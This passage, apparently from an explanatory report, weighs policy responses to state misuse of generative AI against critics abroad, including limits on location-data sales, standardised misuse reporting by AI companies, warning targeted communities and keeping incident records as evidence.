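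Requiring brokers to blur location data would achieve little, because a few approximate places and times are still enough to single out most people. Brokers could sell counts of people per district instead of records of each person's movements. Transport planners would lose some detail, and advertisers would lose much more.

No published account of the surveillance cases mentions purchased location data, so a ban on selling it might not have stopped any of them. Mali's intelligence service took its records directly from the phone networks, and the Chinese cyber police already had a government database to query. Limits on sales would matter more in countries where agencies can't demand the data and have to buy it.

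### Warning the people who were targeted

According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, Pundyk and colleagues want developers to treat governments' pursuit of critics abroad as a separate category of threat, report on it in a standard form and notify the communities affected. They base these proposals on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which require companies to address harm they are involved in. The summary reports no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI up to 8 November.

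Standard reports would let outsiders compare companies and see which kinds of misuse recur, though they would not have stopped any of the operators. Operators would also learn from the reports what gave them away. Anthropic already accepts this drawback to some extent by publishing the template headings and working habits of the offices it catches. An office that reads about its own templates can change them, although it then has to retrain its staff and reformat its reports.

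Notification could help people before anyone acts against them. If the organisers of the march in Vancouver had been told that a Chinese security bureau had asked for its meeting point and route, they might have arranged more stewards or spoken to the police. A warning might also have made Uyghurs in Syria more wary of a friendly stranger who offered to pay for information.

Google and Apple already warn users they believe state-backed attackers have targeted. Reaching them is easy because they are customers. Most of the people in the religious-affairs desk's files may never have used Claude, so Anthropic would have to find out how to reach them. Pundyk and colleagues therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand.

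A general warning avoids compiling a second list of dissidents, but its readers won't learn whether their own names were in the files. That uncertainty could add to the fear that already leads some exiles to give up their advocacy. A badly worded warning could frighten far more people than the operation would have reached. A direct message from an American company might endanger the ten citizens named for "control" inside China if the police were reading their phones. A trusted exile organisation would often be a better messenger than the company, provided the operation hadn't infiltrated it.

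The researchers' last proposal is that companies keep detailed records of each incident as evidence, including anything that points to the people responsible, according to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese-language summary. Some cases of digital repression have escalated to physical harm and then led to civil lawsuits and criminal investigations. The researchers acknowledge that what a company should keep depends on local law and is disputed.

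A company's logs could matter a great deal to a victim, since they may be the only proof outside the security service that an officer asked for a file. But a complete record of the religious-affairs desk's work would contain the dossiers, with birth dates, contacts and possible leverage over each person. A company could encrypt that material and release it only on a court's order. This would reduce the risk of theft, but a government with power over the company could still demand the material. Deleting the targets' details would protect them from both risks, but could leave them unable to prove that they were targets.
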